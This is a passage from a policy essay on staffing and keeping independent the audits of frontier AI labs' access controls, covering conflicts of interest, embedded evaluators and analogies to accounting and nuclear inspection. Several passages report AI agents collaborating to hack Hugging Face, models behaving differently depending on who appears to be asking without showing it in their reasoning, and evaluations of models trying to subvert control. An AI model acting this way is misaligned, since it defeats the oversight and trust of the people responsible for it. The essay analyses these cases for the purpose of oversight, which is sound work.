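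Taken literally, Chiodo's claim would make the shortage hopeless. Suppose a lab has 60 distinct technical roles. One audit would need 60 people, and six simultaneous audits would need 360, nearly three times the technical staff of METR and the UK institute combined. By contrast, a team of eight spending three months at each of the six labs would need 144 person-months, the equivalent of 12 people working for a year. These figures are invented, but they show how much the number of auditors needed depends on whether Chiodo is right.

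Financial auditors hire specialists for particular questions rather than matching their clients' staff. An accountant auditing an oil company, for example, hires a geologist to check the estimate of how much oil is in the ground, because the accounts depend heavily on that number. American auditing standards allow this, but the accountant must assess the geologist's skill and ties to the client, and remains responsible for the audit opinion.

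Accountants also save effort by sampling, but this is riskier for auditors of AI labs to copy. Suppose a lab's systems hold 3,000 permissions and the auditor checks 60 at random. If 5% of them were improper, the chance of drawing 60 proper ones would be about 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. A clean sample therefore gives her roughly 95% confidence that fewer than 5% are improper. That might be good enough for expense claims, where small errors do little harm, but 5% of 3,000 is 150 permissions, and a vice-president needs only one. If the old administrator account is the only fault, her chance of picking it is 60 in 3,000, or 2%.

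She can avoid this problem by using software to compare all 3,000 permissions with the list. Sampling is still useful for work that people repeat, such as the weekly review of the log, but it won't help her find a machine that nobody told her about. For that, she needs someone who has run a cluster.

So Chiodo's rule is partly right, but too strict for an audit of one claim. The team needs every skill whose absence would let someone defeat the control, but no others. The people who choose training data or design the chat window, for example, have little effect on who can copy the model. An audit of whether the model is safe in general would involve many more roles, so his rule fits that case better.

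One person can sometimes cover more than one skill. IQT's *Interrogating RoBERTa* describes how IQT Labs, part of a nonprofit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, enlarged a team that audits AI tools. It added two data scientists, a software engineer experienced in checking the quality of large systems, and a data visualisation expert who had worked on code security. That team was auditing a single AI tool, which is a far smaller job than auditing a frontier lab. But a board could reasonably accept six skills spread over four or five people, if the auditor can say who covers what.

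### How a shortage weakens independence

When few outsiders understand a system, the auditor has to learn about it from the people she is auditing. Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents can be as useless as none. He is probably right, but the engineer who explains the cluster also chooses what to mention. If the engineer forgets or avoids mentioning the program that keeps spare copies of the model, the auditor has no reason to ask about it. She can protect herself a little by asking two engineers separately to draw every route to the model, comparing the drawings, and testing the routes herself. Someone on her team who has built such a system elsewhere would help more.

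That person will often have worked at a lab. The AI Security Institute's chief technology officer led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. This isn't evidence that any of them is biased, and the institute could hardly have become so capable so quickly without such people. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, recent lab employees could do narrow technical tasks for an audit that someone else leads.

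Scarcity strengthens an auditor's position with a lab, because an expert in high demand can more easily replace a lost client, and a lab with a deadline will hesitate to dismiss her. But her other possible clients are mostly labs too, and a board that finds her too lenient will have just as much trouble replacing her.

### Teams of accountants and engineers

The quickest remedy is to combine experts who are already available. Brundage and colleagues propose a lead auditor who hires specialists as subcontractors, or several firms working as a consortium, with the lead auditor responsible for the whole audit. They note that security auditing has an established supply of penetration testers, who are paid to break into a client's systems. The lead auditor should see those testers' findings even when the lab hired them under a separate contract. Otherwise, nobody may notice that separate findings,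 such as an old account and an old machine, are connected.

When several firms share an audit, responsibility can be spread so thinly that each firm assumes another checked the backups. A respected lead auditor may also put its name on the report while a subcontractor with ties to the lab does all the substantive work. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings. A board can require a signature without waiting for a law, and it can also ask for the hours each person worked.

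The accounting profession has begun to build something like this. In October 2026 the AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint certification, which they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. Sensiba, an accounting firm that assesses companies against AIUC-1, says the standard pairs document review with technical tests of the agent.

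The tests are fairly demanding. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) describes how Schellman, the accounting firm Desai runs, assessed AI agents made for auditors, with adversarial tests to follow at least every quarter. KPMG put one of its agents through more than 900 tests to have it certified. The work takes a mixture of skills, and SOC 2 covers some of the work on permissions and logs.

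But AIUC-1 is for companies that sell or use AI agents. It covers areas such as data protection, resistance to attack and whether an agent stays within its limits. A lab could pass while an executive had secret access to an unreleased model. Using the joint offering for the access-control claim would mean extending its scope to the cluster, the copies of the weights and the executives, and adding staff who understand them.

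A wiki entry on the standard, *AIUC-1*, describes an unusual division of labour in which AIUC carries out the technical evaluation and issues the certificate, while the accredited auditor gathers evidence and reports on it. If that is still how it works, a customer's board should also ask which of the two is answerable for a missed fault.

Accreditation is adding firms slowly. Schellman became the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor in February 2026, and the same wiki entry listed no other by May. Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation on 4 November. It therefore took about nine months to go from one accredited firm to at least two, and AIUC-1 is much narrower than the standard a frontier lab would need. The six companies had less than a month between the December agreement and the deadline for hiring their auditors.

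Going faster also carries risks. The Journal of Accountancy reports that technology vendors have made SOC reports more efficient to produce, but that some now promise "fast and easy" ones. The AICPA publishes that journal, and accountants have an interest in discouraging cheaper competitors. Even so, a board under pressure to meet a deadline would find such an offer tempting.

### Training, secondments and public pay

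Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme for individuals. The first tier would cover AI systems, audit method and ethics, and specialists could then qualify in areas such as information security or alignment. People without the qualification could still do limited technical work, and so learn on real audits. They also see academic researchers as a large pool of people with many of the right skills, some of whom would welcome the extra income.

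Nobody has yet shown how fast such a programme would work. It makes sense to start with engineers, because a good cluster engineer could probably learn the basics of audit evidence in weeks, while an accountant might need years to learn how a cluster works. University and national supercomputing centres seem good places to look, because their staff run large clusters and do not work for a lab. Cloud and chip companies employ more people with the right experience, but Google and Nvidia signed the accord, and Amazon and Microsoft have large investments in frontier labs.

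Such engineers may not want to change careers, and a secondment would let them help without doing so. A supercomputing centre could lend an engineer to the audit for three months and then take her back. She would have less need to impress the lab, since her old job would be waiting. The AI Security Institute already takes some people on secondment, though it doesn't say how many. Borrowing the cluster specialist from the lab under audit might be convenient, but it would be unwise.

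For governments, the best evidence that special pay can help comes from the UK institute. It began in 2023 with very few technical people and had more than 100 by January 2026. Its allowance surely played a part, but it also offered early access to unreleased models and a direct line to the Prime Minister's office, so we can't infer from its growth what money alone would do. Hiring also faces limits unrelated to pay. According to the AI Security Institute, the highest security clearance usually requires at least ten years of living in the UK, which rules out many foreign engineers for posts that need it.

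Firms may also stay away because they fear being sued. An auditor earning a few million dollars could face claims many times that size if a lab's model did serious harm, or if the lab's value fell after a critical report. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors would then turn down the riskiest systems, where outside checks matter most. They suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. This protection would have to be narrow, because auditors who could not be sued for careless work would have less reason to be careful.

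### Letting AI do part of the audit

AI tools could help a small team of auditors do much more. The AI Security Institute describes frontier models that can carry out multi-step cyberattacks, find and exploit weaknesses in software, and work alone for days with increasing reliability. An agent with those abilities could search a lab's systems for old accounts and unlisted copies of a model, trying routes that a human team would never have time to try. This is the only remedy here that could plausibly multiply auditors' capacity within months.

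Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches* argues for running many copies of an auditing agent in parallel, which nobody can do with a human expert. The company sells tools for testing AI, which gives it a reason to favor the idea, but it also admits that such agents don't always use their tools as an expert would. Copies also share weaknesses. If ten agents each have a 30% chance of missing an account, and they miss independently, all ten will miss it only about six times in a million. If they are copies that overlook the account for the same reason, the chance that all ten miss it is still 30%.

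An auditor can measure some of this. She could ask the board to have 20 harmless dummy accounts planted in the lab's systems and count how many the agent finds. She could also compare its results with those of her own specialists. Suppose the specialists find 12 improper permissions and the agent finds 15, with 9 on both lists, so that together they have found 18. A standard estimate of the true total is 12 × 15 / 9, or 20, which suggests that about two remain. The estimate assumes that the agent is as likely to find a permission the specialists missed as one they found. If both tend to overlook the same kind of permission, more than two will remain.

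People still have to judge the results. Bacudo (2026) reports in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* that the AICPA has warned accountants that AI can distort evidence and judgement unless firms strengthen supervision and controls. An agent that quickly flags 4,000 possible faults may simply move the shortage from people who can find faults to people who can decide which are serious.

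More awkwardly, the best auditing agent may run on a model made by the company under audit. If the auditor uses that model on the lab's own servers, its staff might be able to read her requests and see which accounts she is examining. The lab could also change the model during the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive for auditors to see directly. This could be useful, but if the lab's own model writes the summary, the auditor has to trust the lab about what the summary leaves out.

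The model may also respond differently to different people. Krywko reports that Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who they appeared to be talking to. When the person seemed to work at an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, and the study did not test whether a model is more lenient toward its maker. But an auditor might not notice if a model responded differently to her, because newer models no longer reveal in their reasoning that they have recognised the person, as older ones sometimes did.

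She could use a rival lab's model instead, but that might expose one company's secrets to its competitor. A model with freely available weights, running on computers she controls, would avoid both problems. Such models are usually somewhat weaker than the best ones, but that hardly matters for comparing 3,000 permissions with a list. In the harder search for hidden routes, she could also use the lab's model and treat anything it finds as a lead to check. She should give very little weight to its finding nothing.

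## Handling job moves and personal ties between auditors and labs

The specialist most likely to find a lab's forgotten administrator account may have worked at the lab, hope to work there next, or be married to someone who works there. These ties create different risks. A former employee may feel loyal to old colleagues, still own shares in the lab, or end up checking her own work. An auditor who wants a job at the lab may go easy on it, and if she gets the job, she brings the lab her knowledge of how audits are done. An auditor whose husband or close friend works at the lab may want to protect that person as well as the company.

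### From a lab to an auditor

METR has recruited several people from the labs it evaluates. Joe Benton came from Anthropic, Josh Engels from Google DeepMind and Tom Cunningham from OpenAI. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports Benton's move without naming him. Bak-Coleman objects to Cunningham's part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. The report evaluated OpenAI, which Cunningham had left the year before, and credits him under "Evaluations and infrastructure".

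None of these moves is evidence of bias, and a former employee who is biased may be biased against the lab. Wired reported in December 2025 that Cunningham had left OpenAI after complaining that its economic research was drifting towards advocacy. People who leave a lab for a safety nonprofit are not a random sample of its staff, and some may judge their old employer more harshly than an outsider would.

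Checking one's own work is a more definite problem. Suppose an engineer wrote the program that backs up a lab's model, then joined an evaluator and now has to judge whether the backups are secure. She may again overlook a flaw she missed when writing the program, and reporting it would mean admitting a mistake. Under American rules for financial auditors, a client's former employee may join the audit firm but may not take part in auditing any period in which she worked for the client.

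That rule suits accounts, which cover a fixed year, better than it suits computer systems. The backup program may run for a decade after the engineer leaves, so an AI version of the rule should depend on which system the person worked on, not how long ago. An auditor's earlier work may also overlap only partly with the audit. Bak-Coleman points to Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on whether its models could be used for persuasion and is listed as a contributor to OpenAI's published safety account of GPT-4o. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o's behaviour in conversations about mental health. The report covered the same model but largely a different question, so disclosure would probably have been enough.

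Curi reports that AI companies and safety officials defend such moves by saying that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that lab employees are well suited to evaluate models. A former insider knows where engineers leave spare copies and which logs nobody reads. In the invented figures used earlier, the independent generalist's audit quality was 0.38. A former insider who finds faults with probability 0.8 does better unless her old ties push her chance of reporting the faults she finds below 0.48, so a board should prefer the generalist only if those ties affect her a great deal. A board can often do better than either by letting the former insider search for faults and having someone else rate them.

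### From an auditor to a lab

The prospect of a job can be worth far more to an auditor than any bonus. METR advertised a computer-forensics post in September 2026 at about $402,000 to $579,000 a year, as Ottenheimer noted in *METR DFIR Role* (2026). Suppose an evaluator earns $450,000, and a lab would pay her $900,000 including shares. If an unwelcome report would cut her chance of a job there from 30% to 10%, and she would stay for four years, writing it costs her

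0.2 × $450,000 × 4 = $360,000

in expected pay. Her employer loses nothing, so a rule about the employer's fees would not catch this.

The prospect of a job at the lab can also give an auditor a reason to report a problem. If finding the administrator account impressed the lab's head of security and raised the auditor's chance of a job from 30% to 35%, the report would be worth $90,000 to her. Whether the prospect of a job makes auditors lenient or careful therefore depends on what employers reward, and researchers have found evidence of both effects.

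*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. It compared their ratings with those other agencies gave the same companies at the same time. The analysts rated their future employers more favourably before they moved, but did not do the same for other companies they rated. This makes it hard to attribute the favourable ratings to general optimism.

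Patent examiners, like AI evaluators, are technical specialists who judge technical claims. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to firms that might have hired them but never did. If AI evaluators behave similarly, a rule that applies only after an evaluator accepts a job will miss much of the problem.

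*The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) studied analysts who rated complex securities such as mortgage-backed bonds. The investment banks that put these securities together often hired such analysts, and tended to choose the more accurate ones. Kempf concluded that the prospect of these jobs can give analysts a reason to do good work. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) reached a similar conclusion about SEC lawyers. Those who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher while at the SEC, perhaps because being tough demonstrated their skill.

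I suspect—

though nobody has tested it directly—that the difference lies in who can see the work. A bank could look back over an analyst's ratings of many deals and see how they had turned out. A company that hires the analyst who rates it has already gained from a single generous rating. AI evaluators are in a mixed position. A lab's head of security would probably be glad to hire whoever found the administrator account, but less so if it belonged to a vice-president with a say in the hiring. Other employers can rarely judge an evaluator's accuracy, because much of the evidence is confidential.

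The danger continues after the move, when the auditor's former colleagues have to audit her new employer. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found that companies with a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director had larger discretionary accruals, the rough measure of profit adjustment described earlier. *Audit Quality and Executive Officers' Affiliations with CPA Firms* (Lennox, 2005) found that companies whose executives had worked for the audit firm were more likely to get a clean opinion. But *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Management* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found no sign that companies adjusted their profits more after hiring finance staff straight from their auditor. Companies that hire former auditors may differ from others in many ways, so none of these studies settles whether such hiring weakens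 audits.

### Job talks during METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR had Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its employees while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman drew attention to this, citing the disclosures in METR's report.

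It is unclear which conclusion someone at METR hoping for a job at Anthropic would have favored. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which might please investors and alarm regulators. But in an audit of access controls, the lab would plainly prefer a clean report.

Still, this assessment left plenty of room for unconscious bias. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several plausible interpretations. Readers could not judge that evidence for themselves. An evaluator who helped interpret ambiguous evidence would have had much more influence than one who only ran measurements, so it would be useful to disclose which of these the person did.

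METR deserves credit for disclosing the talks, which few outsiders could have discovered. But the test in METR's own policy is whether reasonable outsiders would trust the assessment less, and many still would. They would probably have been more reassured if the evaluator had left the project when the talks began.

### The stolen inspection lists at KPMG

KPMG did badly when the PCAOB inspected its work in 2014. The next year KPMG hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had helped inspect the firm. Sweet took confidential documents with him, including a list of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine. According to prosecutors, a senior KPMG partner told Sweet to remember where his paycheck came from.

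Another PCAOB employee, Cynthia Holder, joined KPMG a few months later. Her former colleague Jeffrey Wada stayed at the PCAOB and passed her further lists in 2016 and 2017. Wada had missed a promotion and hoped for a job at KPMG. In 2016 KPMG partners used the leaked information to recheck bank audits before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in early 2017, after a partner who had been tipped off reported it.

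KPMG dismissed the people involved and in 2019 paid the SEC $50 million, in a settlement that also covered staff who had cheated on training exams. Prosecutors had charged six people, but the criminal cases later collapsed after an appeals court held in another case that a regulator's confidential plans are not property under the fraud laws. An AI auditor should therefore not count on fraud law to protect its test plans. It needs explicit confidentiality duties in its contracts with its staff and with the lab.

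Most moves between the PCAOB and audit firms involve no theft, and some may do good. Hendricks, Landsman and Peña-Romera (2022) examined them in *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB*. Their results fit the view that firms gain useful expertise by hiring from the PCAOB, and that later inspections find fewer deficiencies. That could mean better audits, or it could mean that the new recruits know what inspectors look for. Inside knowledge would also have improved KPMG's inspection results if nobody had reported the leak.

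An evaluator who joins a lab could do something similar without stealing a document, because she would remember which accounts her old team tests first and where it usually plants dummy accounts. A cooling-off period helps a little, because methods change, but it is better to make what she remembers less useful. Sweet's list was valuable because it named particular audits months ahead. If an auditor picks the systems to test at random on the morning of each visit, and replaces her dummy accounts whenever a colleague leaves, a former colleague can reveal only the general approach.

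### Marriage, friendship and shared offices

In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI worked together for several days to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

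One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former official who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. Axios covered the appointment on 9 September, two weeks after the report came out.

Nothing published suggests that the marriage affected the findings. The foundation is also supposed to hold OpenAI's business to its mission, so one of its directors might want a frank report. But discussions about a board seat often begin weeks or months before the appointment. Readers would learn more from knowing when these discussions began, and whether the investigator knew of them, than from the date Christiano joined alone.

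American rules for financial auditors bar an audit while a team member's spouse, parent, child or sibling has a role at the client with influence over its accounts, such as director. A similar rule would probably have allowed the investigator's work on the Hugging Face case, which came before her husband became a director, but not work on OpenAI now.

Those rules list relatives but also contain a general test of whether a reasonable investor would think the auditor impartial. The SEC applied it to personal relationships in 2016, when EY paid $9.3 million to settle two cases. In one, an EY partner had a romantic relationship with the chief accounting officer of a company she helped to audit. In the other, EY had asked a partner to befriend a client's finance chief because the account was in trouble, and the partner spent heavily on travel and entertainment with the finance chief.

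Ordinary friendship is harder to regulate. Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR was also working in Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants, who would have a conflict if they had dated or lived with the people they were auditing.

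A rule against close ties to a lab seems right for particular people but too sweeping for a whole organisation. Suppose an evaluator has 25 technical staff, about as many as METR, and each has a 10% chance of a close tie to somebody important at a given lab. The chance that at least one of them has such a tie is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%, so applying the rule to the whole organisation would exclude almost every evaluator of that size. For a team of four, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, and the evaluator could usually replace the person concerned.

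Gyges adds that the personal ties of the accountant's managers matter too, because they control her career. A junior evaluator may hesitate to embarrass her boss's close friend, even if she has never met the friend. The check should therefore cover whoever supervises the team and signs the report. Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. This would cost little compared with an audit and give outsiders better information than rumours about personal ties.

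### What AEF-1 asks about employment

AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company whose system is being tested or for a direct competitor. An evaluator can truthfully answer no if she left the lab last week, finished a consulting contract there last month, or has a written job offer from it. Bak-Coleman found that the assessment of Anthropic recorded "No" despite the job talks, and that Cunningham's recent employment does not appear on the checklist for the *Frontier Risk Report*.

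Beyond its checklist, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts clearly. A careful evaluator would include talks about jobs at a lab, as METR did, but the general requirement leaves each evaluator to decide what counts as a conflict. A specific question about job talks would make reports easier to compare and omissions harder to excuse.

The evaluators' own policies have similar gaps. Transluce removes anyone who currently works for a developer from evaluations of that developer's systems. Its policy also requires staff to report potential conflicts and allows extra scrutiny of their work instead of removal, but it does not mention past jobs or talks about future ones. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes removing people with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. An evaluator with a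 pending offer from that organisation at twice her salary surely has such an interest, though the published summary does not state this explicitly.

Scientific journals have long asked about recent ties. Bak-Coleman notes that *PNAS* treats a competing interest as relevant if it occurred in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. A better question for AEF-1 might be: "In the past four years, has anyone who worked on or supervised this evaluation worked or consulted for the company or a direct competitor, or discussed a job with either?" A second question could cover the same ties among their spouses and close relatives.

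### Rules to write into the contract

A board can put such rules into the auditor's contract without waiting for AEF-1 to change. The periods below are judgements, because no study has found the right length for a cooling-off period in AI.

| Rule | Requirement | Cost in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of past work | Everyone on the team lists work for any lab in the past four years | Almost none |
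| Look-back period | Nobody who left the audited lab within two years leads the audit or rates faults; nobody ever rates a system she built | A few specialists can do only part of the job |
| Shares | Team members sell their shares in the audited lab or stay off the audit | An early tax bill; some people cannot sell |
| Job talks | A team member reports talks at once and leaves the audit | A gap in the team, perhaps at a bad moment |
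| Later employment | Nobody on the team joins the audited lab for a year after the report | Lower expected earnings, so some candidates refuse |
| Family | Nobody audits a lab where a close relative is a director, an executive or responsible for the controls | Small, if the auditor has a substitute |

How much a look-back period shrinks the pool of auditors depends mostly on which labs it covers. Suppose a board can find 30 people with the skills to examine a lab's cluster. Eighteen of them left some lab within the past four years, including three who left the lab under audit within the past two. A four-year bar on people from any lab leaves 12 candidates, while a two-year bar on people from the audited lab leaves 27. The other three can still search for faults while a colleague rates the faults they find. The narrower rule gives less protection, since someone from a rival lab may also be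 biased, but disclosure can deal with much of that.

Any fixed period will miss some older ties to labs. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and has since worked at a university research centre and a philanthropic fund, according to Bak-Coleman. A short work history for each team member would let readers judge such ties for themselves without making hiring harder.

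An auditor who comes from a lab may be unable to sell her shares in it, because private companies often restrict when employees can sell. After a company lists on a stock exchange, staff usually still have to wait some months. Tax is another obstacle. An engineer in California who sells $2 million of shares that cost her almost nothing might immediately owe about a third of the money in tax. Under American law, people who enter federal service can postpone this tax if they have to sell because of a conflict of interest, but people who join a nonprofit evaluator cannot. Extending the rule to accredited auditors would widen the pool at little cost. Someone who cannot sell could audit other labs, although her shares might still gain from a harsh report on a rival.

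A board can copy an existing rule for auditors who consider working for a client. The AICPA's code of conduct requires an auditor who seeks a job with a client, or receives a specific offer from one, to tell her firm promptly. She must leave the audit until she has rejected the offer or stopped seeking the job. American federal employees, who would include CAISI's staff, must likewise stay out of matters that affect a company they are discussing a job with.

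The harm to an audit depends on which evaluator leaves. If one of five leaves an 11-week audit after six weeks, the team loses five of its 55 person-weeks, or 9%. If she is its only cluster specialist, the team loses that skill too. Someone must also review the ratings she has already given. An evaluator who knows this may be tempted to hide job talks with the lab, so leaving the audit should not reduce her pay. The contract should also require the lab to report such talks, since it always knows when it is recruiting one of its auditors.

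A bar on joining the lab afterwards is the most expensive of these rules. In the earlier example, the evaluator had a 30% chance of a job that paid $450,000 more a year. Delaying that job by a year would cost her $135,000 in expected pay (0.3 × $450,000), and a nonprofit might have to offer about that much to keep her. The bar may also be hard to enforce, because METR, Anthropic and OpenAI are all in California, which generally refuses to uphold contracts that stop people from taking a job. A lab could promise not to hire its auditors instead, but such promises can also conflict with state law and competition law, so a reliable bar would probably need a statute.

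The one-year rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act avoids this problem by placing the burden on the audit firm, which loses the client if one of its recent auditors takes a senior finance post at that client. With so few AI evaluators, a similar rule for AI audits could backfire badly, because a lab that disliked its auditor could get rid of the whole firm by hiring one member of the audit team.

An American law on credit rating agencies would fit AI better. When an analyst leaves to join a company she has rated, the agency must review her ratings from the previous year and correct any that the conflict influenced. An AI auditor could do the same whenever a lab hires an evaluator from its team. A colleague without ties to the lab would reassess the faults she had rated, at the lab's expense, and the board would see every rating that changed. The evaluator could still take the job, and the audit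 firm would keep the client. She would also know during the audit that a colleague might review a generous "low severity" rating after she joined the lab.

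## Keeping judgement independent when auditors work inside the company

Rules on shareholdings, past jobs and marriage cover the ties an auditor already has. An auditor who spends months inside a lab will form new ties to the people she eats lunch with and asks for help. Labs have recently begun to let evaluators work this way.

### How the labs have let evaluators in

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would have desks, badges and access to training and safety procedures (Ough, 2026, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*). Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the plan within hours, and Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI.

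Anthropic started in October with six people from METR and gave them company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Six people is equal to more than a fifth of METR's technical staff. They have roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risk (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026).

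OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing how OpenAI tests its models' alignment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

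Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Nightingale's researchers think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

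Some of this work is closer to consulting than to auditing. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz welcomes all four choices but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. The published descriptions of the four assessments cover how models behave and whether monitors catch them, so a board that wants to know which executives can copy a model would have to ask for that separately.

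### What an evaluator learns by being there

An auditor who reviews documents learns how the lab believes its controls work, or would like them to work. Suppose that, under the access policy, engineers log in through a new system that records every session. An auditor who sits near those engineers might hear one of them say that everybody uses the old administrator account when the new system is down. She would not have found this in any document or known to ask about it.

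Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model. Some of the worst risks could arise while only the company's staff use the model. Testing the finished version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

There is little evidence yet of what embedded auditors find. In an earlier exercise, METR found several new weaknesses during three weeks inside Anthropic, but it has described them only in general terms. For its 11-week assessment of Anthropic's research, METR interviewed about 15 employees but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

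That assessment did lead METR to disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. It was less certain in its private report, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator there, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

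Anthropic could have sent METR that private report without letting its auditors work inside the company, though. The episode is therefore good evidence for showing auditors confidential documents, but weaker evidence for having them work on site. Better evidence for working on site would be a fault that METR learned of only from a conversation or from using the lab's tools, but Anthropic redacted so much that readers often can't tell how METR learned something.

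### Sympathy and ignorance

Chiodo objects to embedding auditors in companies. He told Krywko that they get a badge and a desk, enjoy the staff drinks on Friday night and end up finding it difficult to criticize people who have almost become their friends. Edwards warned of the same process, which she called "cultural capture".

Amodei had cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent. Gyges also objects that a bank cannot send its supervisors away, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. An evaluator who wants to stay therefore has a practical reason to remain welcome, as well as a social one.

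The main reply is that an auditor who keeps her distance learns little about the company. Chiodo himself insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and they probably can't get that access without getting to know some of those people. In DeAngelo's terms, embedding should raise the chance that an auditor finds a fault and may lower the chance that she reports it. If embedding doubles the chance of finding a fault, it does more good than harm as long as it cuts the chance of reporting it by less than half.

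Moore and colleagues found no significant effect of closeness in their small experiment, but a short chat about hobbies creates much less closeness than a year of working alongside a company's staff. Industries that have kept inspectors on site for decades offer more relevant evidence.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A typical site has at least two inspectors. Federal rules entitle them to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", which is close to what Amodei promised. The plant must give them an office for their exclusive use, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector is on the way.

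Several rules are meant to keep these inspectors at a distance from the people they watch:

- An inspector may stay at one site for no more than seven years.
- Inspectors may not own shares in the companies they regulate, and NRC guidance restricts socializing with plant staff.
- Inspectors report to a manager in a regional office, often hundreds of miles away, who visits the site and checks on their objectivity.
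- Specialists from outside the plant carry out some of the inspections.

In a small town, inspectors and plant workers will still meet at school events and in the supermarket. The rules allow some contact and leave final decisions to people who have much less of it.

The worst known failure of resident inspection happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a roughly football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. In a report on the NRC's response, the US General Accounting Office (2004) found that inspectors had known of signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognized their importance or fully passed the information on.

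The inspectors' main problem seems to have been a lack of specialist knowledge, rather than friendship. They had the access they needed but could not interpret what they saw. An auditor inside a lab could likewise walk past a machine every day without knowing that it held a spare copy of the model.

Nobody can say how much the distance rules contribute, because almost every American plant has had resident inspectors under similar rules. The seven-year limit also rests on judgement rather than experiment.

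### Bank examiners in New York

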